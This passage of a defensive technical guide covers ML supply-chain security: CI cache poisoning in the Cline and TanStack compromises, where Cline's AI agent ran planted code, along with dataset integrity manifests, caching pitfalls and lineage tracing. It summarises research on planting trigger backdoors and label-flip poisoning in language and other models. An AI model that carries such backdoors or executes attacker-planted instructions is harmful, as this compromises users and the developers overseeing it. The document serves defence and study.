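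Khan demonstrated only the first step of the attack, in a copy of Cline's repository, where the agent ran the planted code in every attempt. Khan inferred the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and did not poison Cline's real cache, although the same caching technique had worked in earlier research on other projects.

The evidence of what the attackers did is less direct. The failed nightly jobs showed a pattern that Khan's public testing tool leaves behind, so someone had probably poisoned the cache by then. Cline confirms that an intruder used a compromised token and explains how the cache could have exposed it. The poisoned cache is the most likely explanation for the theft, though neither Cline's account nor Khan's traces how it happened.

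The harm was limited. Version 2.3.0 also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines. Cline found that the main program file had the same SHA-256 digest as in an earlier release. The only change was to a small settings file, which had a new version number and a command to run at installation. A user who checked only the main program's digest would have accepted the release.

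### TanStack, 11 May 2026

The developers of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries for building websites, had tried to isolate outsiders' code. One of their workflows measured how much each pull request would add to the size of the finished code. It ran the outsider's code in a job with read-only permissions and posted the result from a separate job. But the first job used a setup step that saved the installed libraries to the cache, and the release workflow used the same step with the same cache key.

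SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reconstructs most of the timeline from GitHub's public records. The publishing times come from Rapid7's entry for the vulnerability. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker forks a TanStack repository |
| 11 May, 10:49 | The attacker opens a draft pull request, and the size-measuring workflow runs its code |
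| 10:49 to 11:11 | Four updates to the pull request each run the workflow again |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes all changes from the pull request, closes it and deletes the branch |
| 19:15 | A release job starts and restores the poisoned cache |
| 19:20 to 19:26 | The malicious code publishes 84 versions of 42 packages |
| 22:02 | TanStack switches the workflow to the safer `pull_request` trigger |
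| 22:57 | TanStack changes the cache key so that old entries no longer match |
| 12 May, 08:12 | TanStack turns off caching in the shared setup step |

The poisoned entry sat in the cache for about eight hours. According to saltdata, a maintainer triggered the release job by merging an unrelated change. The job's tests failed, so GitHub skipped the publishing step, but Strobes reports that the malicious code published the packages itself before the job ended.

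TanStack's postmortem, by Tanner Linsley, says the code took an OIDC token from the build machine's memory. A workflow uses this short-lived credential to prove its identity to another service, and npm accepts it in place of a stored password. SafeDep says instead that the attacker published with a stolen GitHub OAuth token. TanStack's explanation fits the provenance records better, because npm had accepted the packages as coming from the release workflow.

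The malware then spread to other projects. A day later, Borecraft (2026) reported that the campaign had reached at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI, the main Python package index. They included Mistral AI's JavaScript and Python libraries for using its models and the Python package from Guardrails AI, which checks model outputs. A model pipeline that fetched the newest version of one of these packages that day could therefore have installed the malware even if it used nothing from TanStack. Pinning an earlier version by its digest beforehand would have prevented this.

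Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims. The security company Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

### Why the malicious packages had valid provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was made, including the source commit and the workflow that built it. npm had valid records for the malicious TanStack packages, and Borecraft rates them at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades how well a build resists tampering. The records were also accurate, since TanStack's release workflow had built the packages from the main branch, but they did not include the cache entry that the workflow had restored.

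Provenance would have been more useful in the Cline case. Someone published version 2.3.0 with a stolen token, so it would have had no provenance record naming Cline's release workflow, and users who required one could have rejected it. Cline now publishes these records with every version. It has also removed caches from the workflows that handle its publishing credentials, since provenance alone would not have made those workflows safe.

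To expose the TanStack attack, the record would have had to cover the cache and trace it back to whoever filled it.

| Field | Value in the TanStack attack | Covered by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow that built the package | TanStack's release workflow | Yes |
| Source | TanStack's main branch | Yes |
| Digest of the restored cache entry | Digest of the poisoned libraries | No |
| Job that wrote the entry | The size-measuring job, started by an outsider's pull request | No |
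| Inputs to that job | The outsider's code | No |

The digest alone would not have helped, because nobody would have recognised it as wrong. The record would also need to show that an outsider's pull request started the job that wrote the entry, and a verifier would need a rule that rejects such entries. The build service would have to write the record from outside the job, since malicious code inside the job could falsify it.

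In the discussion of GitHub's proposal, several users asked GitHub to show where a restored cache came from. One suggested the simpler step of marking the provenance of every build that reads from a cache. This would let users insist on releases built without a cache, though it would not separate good cache entries from bad ones.

### What GitHub has changed since May

The most important change came on 26 June, when GitHub stopped letting a job write to the default branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). The job can still restore entries, and a blocked save logs a warning without stopping the job. This blocks the route used against TanStack. The rule should also cover a workflow like Cline's, because opening an issue meets GitHub's conditions for an untrusted trigger.

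Trusted triggers, such as a push to the main branch or a nightly schedule, can still write to the cache, which leaves a risk if a trusted job processes something an outsider can influence. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* also warns that GitHub announced the change only for its hosted services. Companies that run GitHub Enterprise Server on their own machines have to check whether their version includes it.

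Eight days earlier, GitHub (2026) had released a new version of the standard step that fetches a project's code. Unless the workflow's author opts out, the new version blocks the common ways of fetching an outsider's code into a workflow with full privileges. TanStack's size-measuring workflow followed this general pattern.

In September, GitHub added a `cache-mode` setting, which *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes as a response to recent compromises. The proposed values are `write`, `read` and `none`. GitHub's cache service enforces the setting, so code inside the job can't bypass it. However, the proposal makes `write` the default, so teams have to change their workflows to benefit. One of GitHub's own examples gave a release job `write` access. A commenter objected that a nightly build could still poison such a job, and recommended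 that jobs that publish packages use no cache.

GitHub also offers a more isolated way to run AI agents, called Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in November. By default the agent can only read, and separate jobs make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows that give the agent write permission directly. Cline instead removed its agent and says any future automation will have no shell access.

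#### Logging

Cache permissions have improved much more than cache logging. GitHub's audit log records when someone deletes a cache entry through the API, but trackr.live found no documented event for creating one. GitHub can list a repository's entries with their keys, branches, sizes and creation times, but not the job, person or commit that created them. The poisoned TanStack entry would therefore have looked like any other entry for the main branch.

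A team can partly compensate for this by saving the list at regular intervals and comparing each new entry's creation time with the jobs that were running. This can only suggest which job created the entry, because several jobs may run at once. Monitoring the build machine gives better evidence. In the TanStack attack, one process read another's memory and then contacted unfamiliar servers, and either action would have justified an alarm. GitHub is testing a feature that logs all outgoing network traffic from jobs but can't yet block it.

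The weakness is easier to find before an attack. CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, has a check for workflows that fetch untrusted code and then save to the default branch's cache. trackr.live recommends the check but does not say it would have flagged TanStack's workflow, since nobody has reported running it on the old version. Carta (2026) says in *TanStack Compromised* that a scanner called Depi had mapped the whole attack path weeks before the attack.

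### What each remedy costs

None of the accounts measures how long the remedies take. Khan estimates that a release cache saves a few minutes per build. The hashing times below are based on the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp.

| Remedy | Added time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No cache in release jobs | A few minutes per release | The job may download a newly published malicious version |
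| Separate caches by trust level | Almost none for releases, but outsiders' jobs may have to download libraries again | A trusted job may save malicious files |
| Digest checked on restore | About 3 seconds per GiB | A trusted job may approve malicious files |
| Rebuilding from pinned sources | A few minutes for ready-made packages, possibly hours to compile large libraries | The pinned version may itself be malicious |

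Removing the cache from release jobs is the simplest remedy, and both Cline and TanStack chose it. If it adds five minutes to a nightly release, it uses about 30 extra hours of machine time a year. That seems well worth it to keep other jobs' files away from the publishing credentials.

Separate caches make sense for everything else. On GitHub, outsiders' jobs can restore libraries that a trusted job saved, but can't save their own, so a pull request that changes the lock file may need its jobs to download libraries on every run. Projects should also separate their credentials. Cline used different tokens for nightly and production releases, but the nightly tokens could publish both, so an attacker needed only a nightly token to publish a production release.

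A digest check runs quickly but takes more work to set up, because GitHub Actions has no built-in way to sign cache entries. A trusted job would have to sign a manifest of what it saves, and the release job would have to verify the manifest with a key that ordinary jobs can't reach. The check would then reject an unsigned entry like the one in the TanStack attack. The release job has to check the archive before unpacking it. In Cline's failed nightly jobs, the restored archive apparently lacked the expected libraries but had changed how a later clean-up step behaved.

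For the same reason, reinstalling libraries after restoring a cache isn't enough. Cline's nightly workflow did this, and Khan still considered it vulnerable. A release job that rebuilds from pinned sources should start on a clean machine, download each library and compare it with a digest in the reviewed lock file. If the downloads are slow, the job can cache the original package files and check them against the same digests after each restore. It then skips the download but still has to install the packages.

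Pinning still depends on someone choosing a safe version. Since July 2026, GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. Outside researchers noticed the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes, so even a one-day delay would have kept the malicious versions out of most projects.

The company with the support assistant should probably build releases without a cache, from libraries pinned by digest, and let other jobs restore entries that only trusted jobs can write. The job that fine-tunes the model should also skip the cache and use pinned libraries, because malicious code there could change the model before anyone signs it. Skipping the cache adds a few minutes, which hardly matter in a training run that takes hours.

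## Keeping a fine-tuning dataset unchanged from approval to training

A fine-tuning job that runs trusted code can still train on the wrong records. In the company's second pipeline, people review and approve past support conversations, but the training program reads the data only after other programs have copied, filtered and converted it. A mistake or an attack at any of these steps can change what the model learns.

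### Where the approved and used data can part

Each record in the company's dataset contains a customer's message and a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Here the label is a written reply, but in a dataset for sorting messages it might be a category such as "refund". Each record also belongs to the training, validation or test split. The model learns from the training split, and the team evaluates it on the other two.

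| Step | How the data can change | What would expose the change |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The review page cuts off long replies, so people approve text they haven't read | Showing reviewers the exact text that the program hashes |
| Storage | Someone edits a reply or moves a record to another split | A digest recorded at approval |
| Download | A name or web address now leads to different data | The same digest, checked after the download |
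| Filtering | A new rule removes replies that warn about unsafe products | The filter's commit hash and a digest of its output |
| Tokenising | A shorter length limit cuts the ends off replies | The tokeniser's digest and settings, and a digest of its output |
| Loading | The program skips a shard, repeats records or reads an old cached copy | A count and digest of the records it loaded |

Tokenising converts the text into the numbers the model takes as input. Suppose an approved reply is "You can return it within 30 days, unless you bought it in a sale." If the tokeniser cuts it off after "30 days", the model learns the wrong rule for sale items. The stored file still matches its digest, so a team that checks only the file won't notice. Pinning the dataset to an exact revision doesn't prevent this either, because it fixes only what the program downloads.

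### How few records can change a model

An attacker may need only a few hundred records to do harm, even in a large dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

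The poisoning attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

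#### The fine-tuning experiments

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the backdoor's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

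The experiment doesn't show whether a dataset with far more refusals would resist the backdoor better. Most of the added clean data consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests with a proper refusal always equalled the number of poisoned ones.

It is also unclear how long such backdoors last. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the pretraining backdoors that the researchers tracked through later training did not survive it. These results are less reassuring for a fine-tuning dataset, because fine-tuning is often the last training before release.

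The backdoors in this study were fairly simple, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more data. Later work covers agents, which can run commands as well as write text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack that leads to remote code execution, where the attacker's code runs on someone else's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, describes the same danger from poisoned datasets and checkpoints that enter after pretraining. A team that trains an agent therefore has to protect its checkpoints as carefully as its data.

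#### Changing only the labels

An attacker may only need to change labels, without adding a trigger or any new text. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at junctions in Melbourne. Dahme then changed the labels of 48 truck clips to "car", leaving the sound untouched. Over three training runs, the resulting models mistook an average of 95.7% of trucks in the test data for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

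The 48 labels were only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the truck clips used for training. A rare category is an easy target for this reason, and damage to it barely affects the overall score:

largest possible loss of accuracy = share of the test data in the targeted category

Trucks made up 2.7% of the clips, so a model that got every truck wrong but did as well as before on everything else would lose at most 2.7 percentage points. Similarly, if product recalls made up 1% of the conversations in the company's dataset, a model that gave dangerous advice about all of them could still keep 99% of its previous score.

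The 95.7% figure deserves some caution. If the original model had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying almost all of them should have reduced accuracy by about 2.6 points. The reported accuracy didn't fall, so the original model may already have been poor at recognising trucks. Another row of the results lists 192 changed truck labels, although there were only about 182 truck clips to train on. The experiment also used a single small model, so larger models may behave differently.

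Measuring accuracy separately for each category would have revealed this attack. But the test records need the same protection as the training records, because an attacker who also relabels the test trucks as cars can make the damaged model look accurate.

### Why spot checks aren't enough

A team might try to save time by having someone reread a random sample before training. Suppose an attacker has altered *k* records in a dataset of *N*, and the team rereads *n* of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered record is:

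chance ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

If 50 of 100,000 records have been altered and the team reads a random sample of 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered record is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The team would probably miss the attack even after spending a long day reading the sample.

| Records reread | Chance of including an altered one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 64% |
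| 5,800 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that readers recognise every altered record they see. A reply that gives a refund period of 60 days instead of 30 looks normal. If readers notice only half of the altered records, the chance of catching one in a sample of 1,000 drops to about 22%.

Comparing the sampled records with approved digests would show whether those records had changed, but checking the whole dataset is fast enough to make sampling unnecessary. If the records average 2 kB, the dataset is 200 MB, which Dhekne's library could hash in under a second. A complete check against a trusted digest detects one altered record as reliably as it detects 50.

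### From approved records to a signed manifest

The simplest protection is a signed manifest with a digest for each shard, which is enough if the training program reads the approved shards directly. But many pipelines rearrange the data after approval, for example by converting it to another file format or splitting it into more shards for more machines. This changes every shard's digest even when the records are the same. Digests of individual records avoid this problem and also show which records have changed.

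The company could build and use such a manifest as follows:

1. Run the filters before the review, so that people approve the text the model will learn from. If a filter has to run later, treat its output as a new dataset and approve it again.
2. Give each record a permanent ID and write its contents in one canonical form.
3. Compute a digest for each record that covers the text, label and split.
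4. Put the records in a fixed order and build a Merkle tree from their digests.
5. Tokenise the records and build a second tree from the results.
6. Put both roots in a manifest, along with everything needed to repeat the processing, and sign it.
7. On the training machine, compute the second root from the tokenised records in memory. Stop if it differs from the one in the manifest.
8. Write the verified root into the training log and into the record of every checkpoint.

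#### The digest of one record

The digest in step 3 could be:

record digest = SHA-256( 0x00 ‖ ID ‖ text ‖ label ‖ split )

The program that computes the digest has to mark where each field ends, as with a cache key. Otherwise, someone could move words from the customer's message into the reply without changing the digest.

Hashing the text and label together matters because many datasets keep them in separate files. In Dahme's experiment, digests of the sound files alone would have missed the attack. Dahme's design hashes each clip's ID and label together with the digests of its sound file and of the processed version the model reads. It leaves out the split, although the paper rates the files that define the splits as highly exposed. Without the split in the digest, an attacker could move test records into the training data, and the model would then score well on questions whose answers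 it had already seen.

The tree has to cover the order of the records as well as the records themselves. C2PA, an industry group that develops signed provenance records for media files, says in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of its training data. The manifest should also include the seed, the number that determines how the training program shuffles the records. The program can then verify the records in their stored order before shuffling them.

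#### What else the manifest names

Here is a manifest for the support dataset, with invented and shortened values:

```
{
  "dataset":         "support-replies",
  "release":         7,
  "records":         {"train": 90000, "validation": 5000, "test": 5000},
  "approved_root":   "71c0…",
  "filter_commit":   "3e9a…",
  "filter_rules":    "d802…",
  "tokenizer":       "b1d4…",
  "chat_template":   "46fe…",
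  "max_tokens":      2048,
  "tokenised_root":  "9a35…",
  "shuffle_seed":    1187
}
```

The record counts would reveal a loader that skips a shard or reads one twice. Repeated reads matter because training on 10 poisoned records 25 times each may do much the same harm as training on 250 separate ones, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

The manifest lists the code and tokeniser so that someone else can repeat the processing. A second machine, which the people who ran the first one can't control, tokenises the approved text again and compares the roots. This is easier than checking embeddings because tokenisers produce whole numbers. With no rounding, the same text and settings should give exactly the same result on any machine. Filters that follow fixed rules are also repeatable, but one that uses a language model may not be. In that case, the company should store a list of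 the records the filter removed and have someone approve it.

Dahme signs the manifest with ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum signature scheme. This is a sensible choice for a new dataset because a company may need to show years later what it trained a model on.

#### Checking records as they load

A 100,000-record dataset fits easily in memory, so the training program can hash and train on the same copy. If the dataset is larger, the program can use a Merkle tree to check each record as it reads it. In a tree of 100,000 records, the proof for one record contains 17 digests, or 544 bytes.

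Some training software can check the integrity of dataset items as they load. OpenFL's *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources* describes PyTorch dataset classes that do this using a stored root hash. These classes can combine several data sources in one dataset.

#### The log and the checkpoints

If the company later doubts a release of the dataset, it needs to know which models were trained on it. A root that the training program computed from the records it was about to use is much better evidence of that than a manifest that only lists the dataset beside the model.

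The program should write this root to the training log at the start of the run, together with the digests of the manifest and the base model. Each checkpoint's record should contain the same values, the digest of the previous checkpoint and the position reached in the data. C2PA recommends a similar chain, in which each checkpoint names the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its "ingredients". A fine-tuned model names its base model and the fine-tuning dataset. (One of the guidance's sample entries uses SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have found collisions, so teams that copy the example should change it to SHA-256.)

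These records also protect a run that is interrupted. Suppose a machine crashes after 6,000 steps and someone changes the dataset before the job restarts. The restarted program recomputes the root, compares it with the one in the checkpoint's record, and stops because the two differ. Without this check, the model would train on two different datasets, and the final log entry might list only the second.

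An intruder who controls the training program can write the approved root into the log and train on different data. The company can make this harder by having a separate program read the data, verify it and pass it to the training code, but the machine that runs both still has to be trustworthy.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, often with a caption for each image, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each user downloads the content separately, so the pages and images can change even if the list stays exactly as the publisher approved it.

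*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could change the contents of a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put anything at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker spending $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

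To test how much harm this could do, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They left the captions unchanged because the attacker they were simulating could not edit them. An image model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image in over 90% of attempts.

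The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and counted the visitors without serving any images. They recorded over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

#### What publishers do now

The remedy is to publish a digest of each image with its address, so that the downloader can discard any image that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, publishers added SHA-256 image digests to six datasets: LAION-400M, three parts of the larger LAION-5B, and two of Google's collections of captioned images. The researchers also added an optional digest check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

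Not all new datasets include cryptographic digests. A later revision of the paper lists three released after its first version (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) that had none. Publishing digests also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face-image datasets had digests, but only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset could verify them.

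Users also need to check what a published digest covers. One set of LAION digests covered the text of each image's URL and caption, so they stay the same when the image changes. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when someone resizes or re-encodes an image. An attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Rejecting every file whose digest has changed can discard a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same digest. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website compressing its images. A user who accepted only images with matching digests would have kept only a third of the dataset.

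Fine-tuning datasets are usually small enough to store in full. A company should download the content once, have people review that copy, and store it with its digests if copyright and privacy rules allow. If the rules don't allow this, the company can store only the digests and accept that the dataset will shrink each time it downloads the content again, because items that have changed or disappeared must be dropped.

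### The Hugging Face datasets cache

Many teams load their training data with Datasets, a Python library from Hugging Face. It caches converted and processed data on disk, so a training run may read a file that an earlier run created weeks before. Downloaded files go into a separate cache. Hugging Face's *Cache management* explains that each cache has its own location setting, so clearing or moving one doesn't necessarily affect the other.

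#### What the fingerprint covers

The library uses a value called a fingerprint to decide whether it can reuse a processed dataset. According to Hugging Face's *The cache*, the first fingerprint is a hash of the data in the library's table format. After each processing step, the library computes a new one:

new fingerprint = hash( previous fingerprint, processing function, parameters )

Suppose the company's program removes personal details with a function called `remove_details`. When the program runs again, the library computes the fingerprint for this step and looks for a stored result with the same fingerprint. If it finds one, it loads that result instead of running the function.

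| What changes | Does the fingerprint change? |
|---|---|
| The function's code, or a variable it uses | Yes |
| Parameters such as the batch size | Yes |
| An earlier processing step | Yes |
| The contents of a file that the function opens | No |
| The stored result | No |

The case in the fourth row can produce stale data even without an attacker. If `remove_details` reads its rules from a text file, the fingerprint covers the file's name but not the rules inside it. Someone might add a rule that removes phone numbers, run the program again and get the old result with the phone numbers still in it. Passing the rules to the function as a variable prevents this, because the fingerprint then covers them too.

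The library can also make the opposite mistake and repeat work it has already done, which wastes time but is safer. The developer el-hult (2025) found that renaming a function or folder, or even adding a comment, seemed to cause this. If the library can't hash a function, it gives the result a random fingerprint, displays a warning and computes everything again.

#### Why a matching fingerprint doesn't authenticate a file

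The fingerprint describes how the library should have produced a result and does not depend on the bytes of the stored file. Anyone who can write to the cache folder can therefore replace a file's records without changing its name, and the fingerprint will still match. GitHub's build caches have the same weakness.

Later steps don't reveal the change either. Each new fingerprint includes the previous fingerprint, not a fresh hash of the previous result, so a dataset computed from altered records gets the same fingerprint as one computed from the genuine records.

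The fingerprints in Hugging Face's examples are only 64 bits long. Hugging Face's *Source code for datasets.fingerprint*, from an older version of the library, uses xxHash, which doesn't resist deliberate collisions. That version could also include the cached files' modification times in a fingerprint, but an attacker can restore those times after editing a file. These fingerprints are fine for avoiding repeated work, but they become a problem when several people share a cache folder on a network drive and treat a matching fingerprint as proof that the data is genuine.

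#### The default settings

Two defaults in Hugging Face's Datasets library affect whether a team gets old or unchecked data. The *Datasets documentation* gives the default download mode as `REUSE_DATASET_IF_EXISTS`, so a machine that already has a copy may keep using it after the publisher has corrected the dataset. The default verification mode is `BASIC_CHECKS`. The library can verify checksums, sizes and splits, but the basic setting may not compare the checksum of every file. A team can choose `ALL_CHECKS` instead, and test what that catches by changing one record in a copy of the dataset.

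No verification setting can replace a digest that the company recorded at approval. The library has no information about which records the company's reviewers approved, and a publisher who uploads different data can supply new checksums to match.

The `force_redownload` option makes the library fetch the dataset again. The program should also name an exact revision, because otherwise the library may fetch a newer version that nobody has reviewed. Setting `load_from_cache_file=False` makes the program repeat a processing step instead of reusing the cached result. For the final training run, the company could start with an empty cache folder that only the training account can write to. Reprocessing 100,000 short records with simple rules would probably take a few minutes at most. The program should still compute the Merkle root from the loaded records, since this catches an old or altered file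 from any cache.

### When the approved data is bad

Matching digests don't show whether the approved data was good. If a contractor writes 250 poisoned conversations and the reviewers approve them, the records will match their digests at every later step. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of web pages.

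An attacker can also tamper with data just before a program copies it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which many language datasets include. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do so keeps the edit permanently. For most articles, Carlini and colleagues could predict the copying time to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles, ignoring practical obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. Checking the finished snapshot against its digest would not reveal these edits, because the digest is computed from text that already includes them.

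The company has the same problem if it copies its wiki into a dataset at a fixed time each week. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying pages in a random order, or waiting before including an edit so others have time to correct it. A company wiki may have few readers who would notice a bad edit, so the company would be safer including only versions that a named person has approved.

Sampling is more useful here than after approval, because someone has to read the records to judge them. The team can improve its chances of catching bad records by sampling more heavily from the sources it trusts least. Suppose ten new contractors each supplied 500 of the 100,000 records, and one of them slipped in 50 bad ones. A random sample of 30 records from each contractor, 300 in all, would have a 96% chance of including at least one bad record. A random sample of 300 from the whole dataset would have a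 14% chance.

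## Tracing and repairing the damage when a check fails

When a stored file fails a check, programs may already have been using it for weeks. Replacing the file is then only a small part of the repair, because anything computed from it may also be wrong.

### The order of work

1. Stop programs from reading the bad artifact, but leave it where it is. Pause the jobs that compute other artifacts from it, and any job that deletes old files.
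2. Copy the evidence to storage that the affected accounts can't reach.
3. Work out whether the cause was an attack or an accident.
4. Find the last good version.
5. Find everything computed from the bad one.
6. Close the route by which the change got in. Otherwise an attacker can repeat it during the repair.
7. Delete, recompute or retrain each affected artifact.
8. Restore the service in stages, with extra monitoring.

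The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies of the evidence, including the model's weights and the state of the vector database, before containing an incident. Taken literally, this would leave a bad index in service while someone copies it. But the company can safely switch the assistant to another release before making the copies, because switching doesn't change the bad files.

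Emptying a cache or restarting a server destroys evidence, so the company should stop reading from its answer cache and copy the entries before deleting them. CoSAI also advises keeping the model's raw outputs, because the same prompt may not produce the same answer again.

### Attack or accident

| Cause | Typical signs | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted write | A file is shorter than the size in the manifest | A job log that shows a crash at that time |
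| Format change | Every file's digest differs, but the records inside are the same | Matching record digests, and a commit that changed the converter |
| Legitimate edit without a new manifest | One file has a sensible change | The editor confirms the exact change by phone or in person |
| Attack | No job or person can explain the change | Unfamiliar logins or other unexplained changes |

An employee's account name in the log doesn't prove that the employee made the edit, because an attacker may have stolen the password. An attacker can also cut a file short to imitate a crash. The company should assume an attack until someone has explained every difference. Even if the cause was an accident, the company has to repair whatever used the bad file.

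If someone altered the file after the company signed it, the last good version may be a backup of the same release, which has to match digests stored away from the affected system. If the company signed bad content, every digest will match, so someone has to compare successive releases to find where the error first appeared.

### Finding everything computed from a bad file

If each program records the digests of its inputs and outputs, finding the affected artifacts becomes a search through a graph. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, call it a lineage graph. Its nodes are artifacts, and its edges are the steps that turned one into another. The search works like this:

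```
affected = {digest of the bad file}
repeat until nothing new appears:
    for each record with an affected digest among its inputs:
        add the digests of its outputs to affected
```

Following the edges backward from a bad answer leads to its possible sources. The records should identify files by digest rather than by name, because someone can reassign a name to a different file.

Some tools keep these records in a graph database. According to *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025), a query can then find which dataset version a model was trained on. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems that also record who approved each step.

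Investigators can't trace bad data to every model derived from it unless someone recorded which models used it. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all the image generators derived from that dataset.

Links can also be missing within a single project. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a pipeline step only when one of its declared inputs changes. In 3.3% of the commits, DVC would have reused an old result even though the step's imported code or settings had changed. This affected 31% of the projects.

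A lineage search that relied on the same declarations would miss everything downstream of an undeclared input. Automatically adding each step's imported code to the declarations reduced the error rate to 0.4%, and the pipelines still avoided 81.6% of the work, down from 83.4%. The true error rates may be higher, because the analysis couldn't detect every file that a program opens. A company that doubts its records can also check everything that any program able to read the bad file wrote after the file appeared.

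### Atlas and signed claims

An intruder who can edit the lineage records can hide affected artifacts from the search. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that makes such edits detectable. It records each step, or transformation, as follows:

1. Atlas hashes every artifact that enters or leaves the step.
2. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from other software.
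3. When the step finishes, Atlas signs a record of the digests, the software and the operations, using a key generated inside that environment.
4. The record includes the hash of the record for each verified input, which links the steps into a chain.
5. Atlas adds the record to an append-only log.

The chain links each output to its inputs. To find everything computed from a bad file, a company also needs an index that lists the outputs of each input. It can build this index from the log.

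After a failed check, Atlas discards only the cached results for the affected components. In two case studies that fine-tuned small language models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary. They also note that hardware support for attesting GPUs, which do most of the computation in training large models, is still limited.

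The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a simpler approach that doesn't need special hardware. Whoever produces a model signs one or more claims about it:

| Type of claim | What the signer asserts |
|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has this digest |
| Provenance | This process produced the model from these inputs |
| Property | The model has this quality, such as a score on a named test |

The same types of claim can cover datasets. Only provenance claims supply the links for a lineage search, so a company that signs only digests can detect an altered file but not trace its effects. If a signer lies, the Coalition's approach lets users reduce their trust in that signer, and they should then recheck the signer's other claims.

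Recomputing an embedding can expose a false claim about it, but this check is much harder for a trained model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that training can't be repeated bit for bit, so a matching digest doesn't show that a model came from the process its record describes.

### One altered file

Suppose an attacker edits `returns.txt` in the company's copy of the handbook, and nobody notices for three weeks. During that time, a program also uses the file to draft 120 practice conversations for the fine-tuning dataset. Reviewers compare them with the altered text and approve them. The lineage search finds the following:

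```
returns.txt
└── 40 chunks
    ├── 40 vectors
    │   ├── customer index ── cached answers
    │   └── staff index
    └── 120 training records
        └── dataset release 7 ── fine-tuned model
```

| Artifact | Repair |
|---|---|
| `returns.txt` | Restore it from a verified copy |
| 40 chunks | Delete them and split the restored text again |
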